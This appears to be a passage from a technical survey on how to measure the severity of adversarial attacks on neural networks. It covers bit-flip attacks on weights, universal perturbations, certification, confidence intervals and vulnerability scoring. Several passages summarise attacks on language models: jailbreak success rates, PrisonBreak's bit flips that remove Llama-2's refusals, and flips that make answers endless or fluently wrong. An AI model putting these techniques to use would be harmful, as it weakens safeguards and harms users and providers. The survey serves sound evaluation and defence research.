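A measured loss of accuracy is a lower bound on the worst loss an attacker could cause under the same limits. If 13 bit flips ruin a network, flipping the same bits in the same network will ruin it again, so that much damage is certainly possible. A failed attack doesn't show that the network is safe, because a better choice of bits might have succeeded.

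### Weak attacks make models look robust

Galil and colleagues tried four versions of an attack on the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. One version ruined the model with two sign flips. The weakest version ranked the weights using one run on random input and chose from the whole model instead of only the first five blocks. It had not removed 90% of the accuracy after 100 flips.

Someone who tried only that version would wrongly conclude that the model can withstand 100 flips. Its weakness wasn't obvious beforehand, since it used more information and had more weights to choose from.

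Attacks on inputs have the same problem, which Cinà and colleagues trace to three flaws in how researchers test these attacks. Researchers use different models and different measures of success, such as the success rate at a fixed perturbation size or the median perturbation size needed for the attack to succeed. Developers of software libraries often rewrite an attack without checking their version against the original code. Researchers also give some attacks more computation than others, for example through repeated restarts or extra tuning.

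*AttackBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name and used it to compare more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations. The attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, and the tests cover nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every attack gets the same number of queries, where each run of the network and each gradient computation counts as a query. The benchmark also keeps the best perturbation an attack finds at any point, whereas many libraries return the last one.

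For each network, AttackBench combines the results of all the attacks into one curve of the lowest accuracy any of them reached at each perturbation size. An attack's "optimality" score measures how close its own curve comes to this one, with 100% for a perfect match.

The same attack could perform very differently depending on the library. APGD, for example, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A researcher using the second library could have greatly overestimated a network's robustness. Other implementations crashed or mishandled the labels, and only four attacks consistently came close to the best results.

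Even an optimality of 100% means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better. The combined curve is a lower bound on the possible damage, because a new attack could lower the accuracy further. AttackBench doesn't cover universal perturbations or bit flips, but researchers could compare bit-flip searches in the same way, by recording the lowest accuracy any search reached with each number of flips.

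### Certificates give the opposite bound

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a certain kind can do more than a certain amount of damage. Together, a certificate and an attack put limits on the true worst case:

accuracy guaranteed by a certificate ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the best attack found

Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier, the first tool to provide such proofs for quantized networks under bit flips. It takes an image, or a small region of similar images, and checks whether an attacker could change the label by flipping up to four bits in any one parameter. It works as follows:

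1. Find the range of values that the parameter could have after the flips. One flip can turn an 8-bit weight stored as 85 into any of eight values between −43 and 117.
2. Compute limits on the output of every later neuron for the whole range at once, instead of testing each value separately.
3. If the original class still has the highest score everywhere within these limits, the parameter is safe. If not, split the range in half and try again.
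4. For any parameters that remain, write the question as an exact set of equations and inequalities. A solver then either finds a harmful flip or proves that there is none.

The last step is needed because the limits in step 2 are wider than the range of outputs the network can produce, so a parameter can fail step 3 and still be safe. Working with whole ranges made the first three steps up to 30 times faster than testing each value.

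BFAVerifier settled all 2,160 checks on a set of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. One group of 120 checks covered 20 images for each of six networks with 8-bit weights. In that group, it proved 51 cases safe from any single bit flip and found a harmful flip in the other 69.

The share of safe parameters can be misleading. In a network with five layers of 50 neurons, 99.9% of the parameters were safe for a typical image, yet each of the 20 images had at least one flip that changed its label. Zhang and colleagues ran 165 checks on networks that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. For every property they tested, an average of at least 98% of the parameters were safe, but 133 checks found a harmful change to a single parameter.

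A network's accuracy under the worst single flip could be much higher than its guaranteed accuracy, because BFAVerifier looks for the worst flip for each image separately, whereas an attacker has to choose one flip for all images. The digit network's guaranteed accuracy on the 20 images is 0%, but it may be that no single flip makes the network misclassify more than a few of them.

The method also works only for small networks. The largest one in which BFAVerifier checked every parameter has five layers of 100 neurons and about 130,000 parameters. BFAVerifier settled 306 of 360 checks there, and the rest ran out of time. In networks with up to 6.1 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues checked only a random sample of parameters in each layer, so their results guarantee nothing about the others. The ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues ruined with 13 flips has about 90 times as many weights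 as the largest fully checked network.

Those 13 flips would also fall outside the guarantee, which covers changes to only one parameter. Zhang and colleagues justify this limit by arguing that flipping several chosen bits is slow and unlikely to succeed in practice, but Yao and colleagues had already flipped up to 24 bits in real memory. Extending the proof to two parameters would require covering about 8.4 billion pairs in the network with 130,000 parameters.

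Theoretical results suggest that certification will remain difficult. Zhang and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case without the running time growing explosively with the size of the network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that uncertain parameters can make verification harder than uncertain inputs do. If only the input changes, each layer multiplies unknown values by constant weights, but if the weights can change too, the equations contain products of unknowns because each layer's weights multiply values that depend on the weights of earlier layers.

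Wurm shows that this makes the problem as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. The problem is this hard even for networks whose layers only multiply and add, although the corresponding questions about inputs are easy for those networks. But the proof concerns many parameters that vary continuously, while a bit flip allows only a few values. It is also a worst-case result, so particular networks may be easier to certify.

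A simpler kind of guarantee uses the network's margin, which is the lead of the top score over the next one. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives a lower bound on the size of a weight change that can alter a given input's label. Suppose the top score leads by 4, and a weight change of size 1 can move any score by at most 2. A change smaller than 1 cannot lower the top score and raise the next one enough to close the gap, so the label stays the same. Such guarantees tend to be weak for deep networks, because they assume that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can.

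### Sampling error

Even with a good attack, the measured accuracy depends on which questions or images are in the test. Before the attack, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 78% of maths questions correctly (39 of 50). A different set of 50 questions would probably have given a slightly different score.

The usual 95% interval for the true accuracy is:

78% ± 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 50) = 78% ± 11.5 points

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every question wrong, because the interval then has zero width, implying that the true accuracy is certain to be 0%.

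They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured accuracy, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 39 correct answers out of 50, the interval runs from about 65% to 87%. For 0 out of 50, it runs from 0% to about 7%. These intervals are so far apart that sampling error can't explain the collapse after two bit flips.

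A drop of ten points is much less clear. If the model had got 34 questions (68%) right after an attack, the interval would be about 54% to 79%, which overlaps heavily with the first one. The overlap doesn't rule out a real drop, because the model answered the same questions both times. Bowyer and colleagues describe how to take this into account by analysing the change on each question.

One way to check whether a drop in accuracy could be due to chance is to count the answers that changed. If the attack had no real effect on accuracy, each change would be equally likely to be a loss (right to wrong) or a gain (wrong to right). On a test set of 50 examples, the strongest evidence for a ten-point drop would be five losses and no gains. The probability of all five changes going the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. With ten losses and five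 gains, the drop is still ten points, but the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 30%.

The same caution applies to Galil and colleagues' suggestion that random sign flips harm language models more than image classifiers. The drops they report for language models are only a few answers each, which could be due to chance.

Sampling error is rarely a problem for image classifiers. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about one percentage point with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 0.4 points with ImageNet's 50,000. But these margins cover only the choice of test cases, not the variation between training runs that Hector and colleagues found.

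### The best of several tries

Many attacks involve chance, for example in which images guide the search, so researchers run them several times. Reporting only the best run can make an unreliable attack look dependable. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A 20% chance of success per try gives an 83% chance of at least one success in eight tries. Each of GPUHammer's worst-case figures is based on 50 tries, and over that many, even a 2% chance per try gives a 64% chance of at least one success.

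Papers on bit-flip attacks differ in whether they report an extreme result or an average. Guo and colleagues give the lowest accuracy they saw after an attack, along with the number of flips that produced it or the number at which the program crashed. Galil and colleagues compare attacks in a table where some results are the best of five trials. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack meant to lower a language model's accuracy while keeping its text natural. Its test of how many questions the attacker needs gives averages over three runs.

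The attack's best result is the right one to report for the worst case because it is the tightest bound on what an attacker could do. It is also realistic for an attacker who has a copy of the model and can test many lists of flips privately before using the best one on the victim. An attacker who gets only one try on the victim's machine should expect the average result.

The number of tries also has to fit the threat model. Galil and colleagues' simplest attack assumes that the attacker can't run the model. Such an attacker couldn't test whether to choose weights from the first five blocks or from the whole model, and the better option differed between Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-4B. Picking the better result for each model gives the attacker knowledge that the threat model rules out.

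### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) study jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a language model to comply with harmful requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they argue that two success rates can be compared only if it makes sense to compare the quantities being estimated and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

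Their main example is a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation, whose developers reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an older method, GCG. The developers generated 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that response complied. With GCG, they generated one response per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the difference between 89% and 31% doesn't show that the new method is better.

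Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had a reported success rate of 88% on this model, using around 50 tries per request. The two studies judged responses slightly differently, but the sophisticated jailbreak may have worked little better than repeating the plain request.

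The choice of cases can also distort a success rate. Those 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, but some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Judging errors matter too. If the true success rate is α, the average measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes that the judge accepts) × α + (share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts) × (1 − α)

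In one example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks that need access to a model's weights, because these require a different set-up. But their first condition still applies fully to attacks on accuracy. The success rate of a single bit-flip search is not comparable with that of the best of eight searches, and different formulas for "attack success rate" measure different things even when the number of tries is the same.

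Counting an input as a success if any of several tries works would be even more misleading for a universal perturbation, which adds the same pattern to every input. Suppose five patterns each make a classifier fail on a different fifth of the images. The pooled success rate would be 100%, but an attacker using any one of the patterns would succeed on only 20%.

A language model's score after an attack can depend heavily on how strictly the researchers mark its answers. This is much less of a problem for image classifiers, because a computer can compare each predicted label with the reference label, though some reference labels may be wrong.

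The choice of cases affects the reported severity for every kind of model. For example, the damage from Huang and colleagues' universal perturbations varied widely between datasets, so the overall average depends on which datasets they included.

### What a report should state

To make a severity figure comparable with others, a report needs to state:

- the exact model, including its weights and number format, and how many separately trained copies the researchers attacked;
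- the test set, the number of test cases, and how the researchers marked the answers;
- the accuracy before and after the attack, the chance level, and the formula for any other measure;
- the budget, and which bits or pixel values the attacker could change;
- what the attacker knew, and whether the attacker could run the model;
- the number of tries, the average and the worst result, and how many tries failed;
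- the computing effort and the code used, for the new attack and for any older attacks in the comparison;
- a 95% interval, at least for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

Publishing the model's answer to each test case before and after every attempt would also let other researchers calculate whichever measure they need, compare the answers in pairs, and see whether different attempts broke the same cases. Chouldechova and colleagues found that it is often impossible to correct an unfair comparison afterwards without such records, and they had to run new experiments for their own study.

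## What harm does lost accuracy fail to show?

An attack can do serious harm while a model's average accuracy barely changes. It might disable a defence, ruin accuracy on a single class, or make every answer take much more time and computing power. Even when average accuracy falls, the size of the drop doesn't show how long the attack will go unnoticed.

### Flips that remove a defence

Adversarial training, or training on perturbed images, makes adversarial examples less effective. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (Ghavami, Movi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack meant to undo this protection without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. The attack computes two gradients for each bit, one for the error on ordinary images and one for a robustness score, and flips the bit only if the gradients indicate that both the error and the score will fall.

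The table gives the results for four small image classifiers with 8-bit weights.

| Network | Flips | Accuracy before flips | Accuracy after flips | Robustness without adversarial training | Robustness with adversarial training | Robustness after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-3 | 30 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 0.154 | 0.591 | 0.237 |
| FCN-2 | 49 | 89.4% | 89.0% | 0.081 | 0.716 | 0.194 |
| LeNet-5 | 71 | 79.8% | 78.9% | 0.163 | 0.504 | 0.201 |
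| AlexNet | 101 | 72.6% | 72.0% | 0.096 | 0.683 | 0.196 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every network, while robustness fell by between 59.9% and 72.9%. By this score, the flips removed between 81% and 89% of the benefit of adversarial training.

However, the score measures robustness only indirectly. It is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, divided by the image's length as a vector and averaged over all images. A network can become less confident without becoming easier to fool. For example, halving the outputs that a network converts to probabilities would bring those probabilities closer together, but it wouldn't change the label of any image, perturbed or not. Ghavami and colleagues show a few images that needed a smaller perturbation after the flips, but they don't report accuracy on perturbed images, which would be a better test.

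Language models can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests while keeping most of their accuracy. According to *SilentStriker*, an earlier attack called PrisonBreak used three bit flips to cut Llama-2-7B's refusal rate for such requests by 86%, while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on harmless tasks.

### When an average hides a ruined class

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of images right in each of ten equally common classes. An attack then lowers one class to 0% and leaves the others alone. The average is now:

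(9 × 90% + 1 × 0%) / 10 = 81%

If a classifier has ten equally common classes and recognises 90% of the examples in each, an attack that makes it miss every example of one class lowers average accuracy by only nine points. With 100 classes, the same attack would lower it by 0.9 points. The average is badly misleading if the classifier is in a car and the class it can no longer recognise is "pedestrian".

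Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, designed universal perturbations to damage only chosen classes. They argue that a pattern that disrupts every class makes the network's failure obvious. On CIFAR-100, a pattern computed only from images of five chosen classes lowered accuracy by 63 points in those classes, but also by 54 points in the other 95. They therefore used equal numbers of images from the chosen classes and the rest, and penalised any pattern that disturbed the rest.

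The table gives some of their results.

| Network and test set | Classes attacked | Clean accuracy in those classes | Drop in those classes | Drop in the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 7 of 10 | 90.8% | 81.3 points | 4.7 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 7 of 10 | 92.1% | 69.2 points | 3.1 points |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 5 of 100 | 65.2% | 49.0 points | 16.5 points |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Aircraft (3 of 1,000) | 86.0% | 78.7 points | 16.1 points |
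| VGG16, ImageNet | Space objects (3 of 1,000) | 56.7% | 20.0 points | 18.5 points |

The patterns were selective, but the other classes still lost between about 3 and 24 points across the main experiments. For space objects on VGG16, the pattern was hardly selective.

In the aircraft example, average accuracy across ImageNet would fall by about 16.3 points, and the aircraft classes would account for only 0.2 of those points. An operator who tracked the average would see that something was wrong, but not that accuracy on aircraft had fallen to 7.3%.

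Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal a drop in a single class, but it requires enough test images of each. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for one class is about 11 points, so a small drop could easily be due to chance.

### Large losses are easier to notice

A model reduced to guessing or writing gibberish will probably not stay in service for long. *SilentStriker* compares two attacks on an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of them, GenBFA, cut accuracy on school maths problems from 65.7% to 0% and also ruined the model's writing. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.5 to about 550,000, and GPT-4o's rating of how natural its answers sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 66.0 to 0.

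The new attack looks for flips that make the important words in the model's original answers less likely, and it penalizes flips that raise perplexity. After 50 flips, accuracy was 7.6% and naturalness was still 61.1, so the answers were mostly wrong but read almost as well as before.

A high naturalness score doesn't make an attack undetectable, since anyone who checked the maths would soon notice such a large loss. Stealth also makes the attack far harder to carry out in real memory, because it takes fifty exact bit flips, whereas GenBFA needed three on a similar model.

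A small loss can do more harm than a large one if it lasts long enough:

extra mistakes = accuracy lost × queries per hour × hours until someone fixes the problem

Lost accuracy doesn't show how long an attack lasts. Suppose a service handles 10,000 queries an hour. An attack that lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points for one hour causes 6,000 extra mistakes. An attack that lowers it by three points for 30 days causes 216,000, or 36 times as many.

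Small losses are also harder to detect by checking answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop with an ordinary 95% test, an operator needs to check roughly this many randomly chosen answers:

answers needed ≈ 7.84 × *a*(1 − *a*) / *d*²

Here *a* is the usual accuracy and *d* is the drop. If *a* is 90%, detecting a three-point drop takes about 800 answers. The formula doesn't work for very large drops, but five answers are usually enough to notice a fall from 90% to 30%.

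An operator can detect many bit flips with little effort by regularly giving the model the same test inputs and looking for changed answers. This wouldn't reveal a universal perturbation, because the model still gives its usual answers to clean inputs.

### Answers that never end

Some attackers flip bits to waste computing power rather than to cause mistakes. A language model stops writing when it produces a special end marker. If the flipped bits make that marker very unlikely, the model continues until it reaches the operator's length limit.

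Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BitHydra*, made ten 8-bit language models write longer answers by flipping one to four bits in each. They changed only the weights that determine the score of the token that ends an answer, so the relative probabilities of all the other tokens stayed the same. Before the attack, the models' average answer lengths ranged from 206 to 1,117 tokens. Afterwards, 90% to 100% of answers reached the 2,048-token limit.

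For Llama-3-8B, one flip raised the average answer length from 260 tokens to 2,048. At $40 per million output tokens, the price that Yan and colleagues cite for OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, the cost of an average answer would rise from about 1 cent to 8 cents. A higher length limit would allow larger increases. Longer answers also keep the hardware busy longer, so other users may have to wait.

Attackers can also use specially written prompts to provoke very long answers, but they have to pay for those answers themselves. Flipped weights lengthen everyone's answers, so other users and the provider bear the cost.

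The effect was weaker when the models' word choice was more random, but 71% of Llama-3-8B's answers still reached the limit at the most random setting tested. After Yan and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models as a defence, 81% to 94% of answers still reached the limit.

Yan and colleagues report that the models often repeated the same phrases or ideas indefinitely, which a user would notice. They still call the attack stealthy because readability and grammar scores changed little, but neither score measures repetition or whether the answer is correct.

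In the Groundhog attack, Lin and colleagues lengthened the answers of mixture-of-experts models by flipping bits in the router, the part that chooses which experts process each token. They had found that certain experts are especially active when an answer is about to end. The table gives results for sorting news stories by topic, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Average length compared with original | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
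|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 26 times | 83.8% | 80.0% | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| GPT-OSS | 6.6 times | 80.0% | 79.0% | 1.36 | 1.56 |
| Phi-3.5 | 2.3 times | 85.6% | 75.0% | 1.13 | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | 465 times | 81.0% | 16.0% | 1.35 | about 4,400 |

Lin and colleagues' attack on Mixtral looks minor when measured by accuracy, but it made the model's answers 26 times as long. The attack used 111 bit flips, three for each of 37 experts, which is far more than Yan and colleagues needed for the models they attacked. Lin and colleagues flipped the bits in software and didn't test the attack in real memory.

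The largest ratios are mainly due to short original answers. A one-word answer that grows to 1,024 tokens becomes about 1,000 times as long. The paper's introduction gives a maximum increase of 87 times, but its results include an increase of 87,300%, or about 870 times.

Perplexity can also miss serious damage. When Lin and colleagues attacked a single layer of DeepSeek, its accuracy at classifying film reviews fell from 91.9% to 2.0%, while perplexity rose only from 1.69 to 1.81. This may be because repetitive text is easy to predict.

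The harm can be greater for agents, which call a model many times to complete a task. Lin and colleagues disabled the relevant experts, without bit flips, in a model working as a coding agent. The agent then wrote about six times as much planning text and reached its step limit on all ten tasks.

A length limit caps the computation used for each answer but doesn't repair the model. Software can also stop repetitive answers, but Lin and colleagues point out that some legitimate answers are repetitive too.

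### Choosing a measure for each harm

The best measure depends on what the attack damages.

| Harm | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A defence against adversarial examples stops working | Accuracy on perturbed inputs, before and after the flips | A weak input attack makes the model look robust |
| A few classes fail | Accuracy for each class | Small classes give uncertain results |
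| Text becomes garbled | Perplexity or a naturalness score | Fluent wrong answers and repetition can score well |
| Answers become too long | Cost per query, and the share of answers that reach the limit | Results depend on the limit |
| The attack goes unnoticed | Detection rate, false-alarm rate and time to detection | Results depend on how the operator monitors the system |

A detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. If a service gives a million normal answers a day, a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of them would raise 10,000 false alarms a day.

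### How official scores rate these faults

Security organisations usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends partly on how hard the flaw is to exploit, including whether the attacker needs an account on the machine. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data correct) and availability (keeping the service running). The widely used version 3.1 rates each kind of damage as none, low or high.

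Accuracy loss leaves out most of what CVSS covers, but CVSS is a crude measure of wrong answers. An attack that lowers accuracy from 90% to 40% and one that lowers it from 90% to 10% could both count as high damage to integrity.

CVSS scores for Rowhammer rate the memory, regardless of which model is stored in it. MITRE's *CVE-2021-42114* (2021) covers Blacksmith, a Rowhammer technique that flipped bits in all 40 of the DDR4 memory devices tested. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre gave it 9.0, a critical score. The record's examples of harm are taking control of the operating system and corrupting encryption keys, with no mention of neural networks. An attacker who can do either may have little need to lower a classifier's accuracy.

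Organisations can score the same flaw differently. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-42114* lists scores of 8.3 for Blacksmith from both Red Hat and the US National Vulnerability Database. Under the CVSS formula, the Swiss score differs only because it assumes that an attacker could strike from anywhere on a network, while the other two assume that the attacker must be on an adjacent one.

The version of CVSS can matter even more. Tenable's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025) lists three scores for Phoenix, a Rowhammer attack on newer DDR5 memory: 2.1 (low) under version 2, 5.5 (medium) under version 3.1 and 7.1 (high) under version 4.0. The version 3.1 score counts only damage to integrity, while the version 4.0 score also counts high damage to other systems that depend on the memory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses separate categories to help organisations decide how urgently to respond. GCVE (2025) lists CISA's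 assessment that a proof of concept for Phoenix exists, attackers can't easily automate the attack, and the technical impact is partial.

Some relevant flaws have no severity score. In August 2026, OSG (2026), a research-computing network, noted that GPUThor had no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and that the risk varied with the device and its settings. For attacks on inputs, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, published a general warning about adversarial misclassification in March 2020. The warning shows a CVSS score of 0 only because every field is blank. CERT/CC says the impact varies widely with the model's purpose and the system around it.

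Some organisations have created severity schemes for AI. Microsoft (2023) added a category called "inference manipulation" for attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model itself. Universal perturbations fit this definition, but bit flips in the weights don't. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to carry out.

The security nonprofit OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents. According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS combines a CVSS score with a score for the risks from the agent's abilities and access, then adjusts for the threat and any protections. It could help rate a corrupted coding agent, but it is less relevant to an image classifier that only outputs labels. It was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

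Critics argue that general severity scores don't suit AI well. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic behaviour and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify and report. *Beyond CVSS*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that fixed scores work for ordinary software because each type of bug has a fairly stable impact. For harms that depend on how people use an AI product, it recommends a custom scale based on the product, its audience and the worst outcomes for the customer. On such a scale, a three-point loss of accuracy in a pedestrian detector could rank above a total loss of accuracy in an app that sorts holiday photos.
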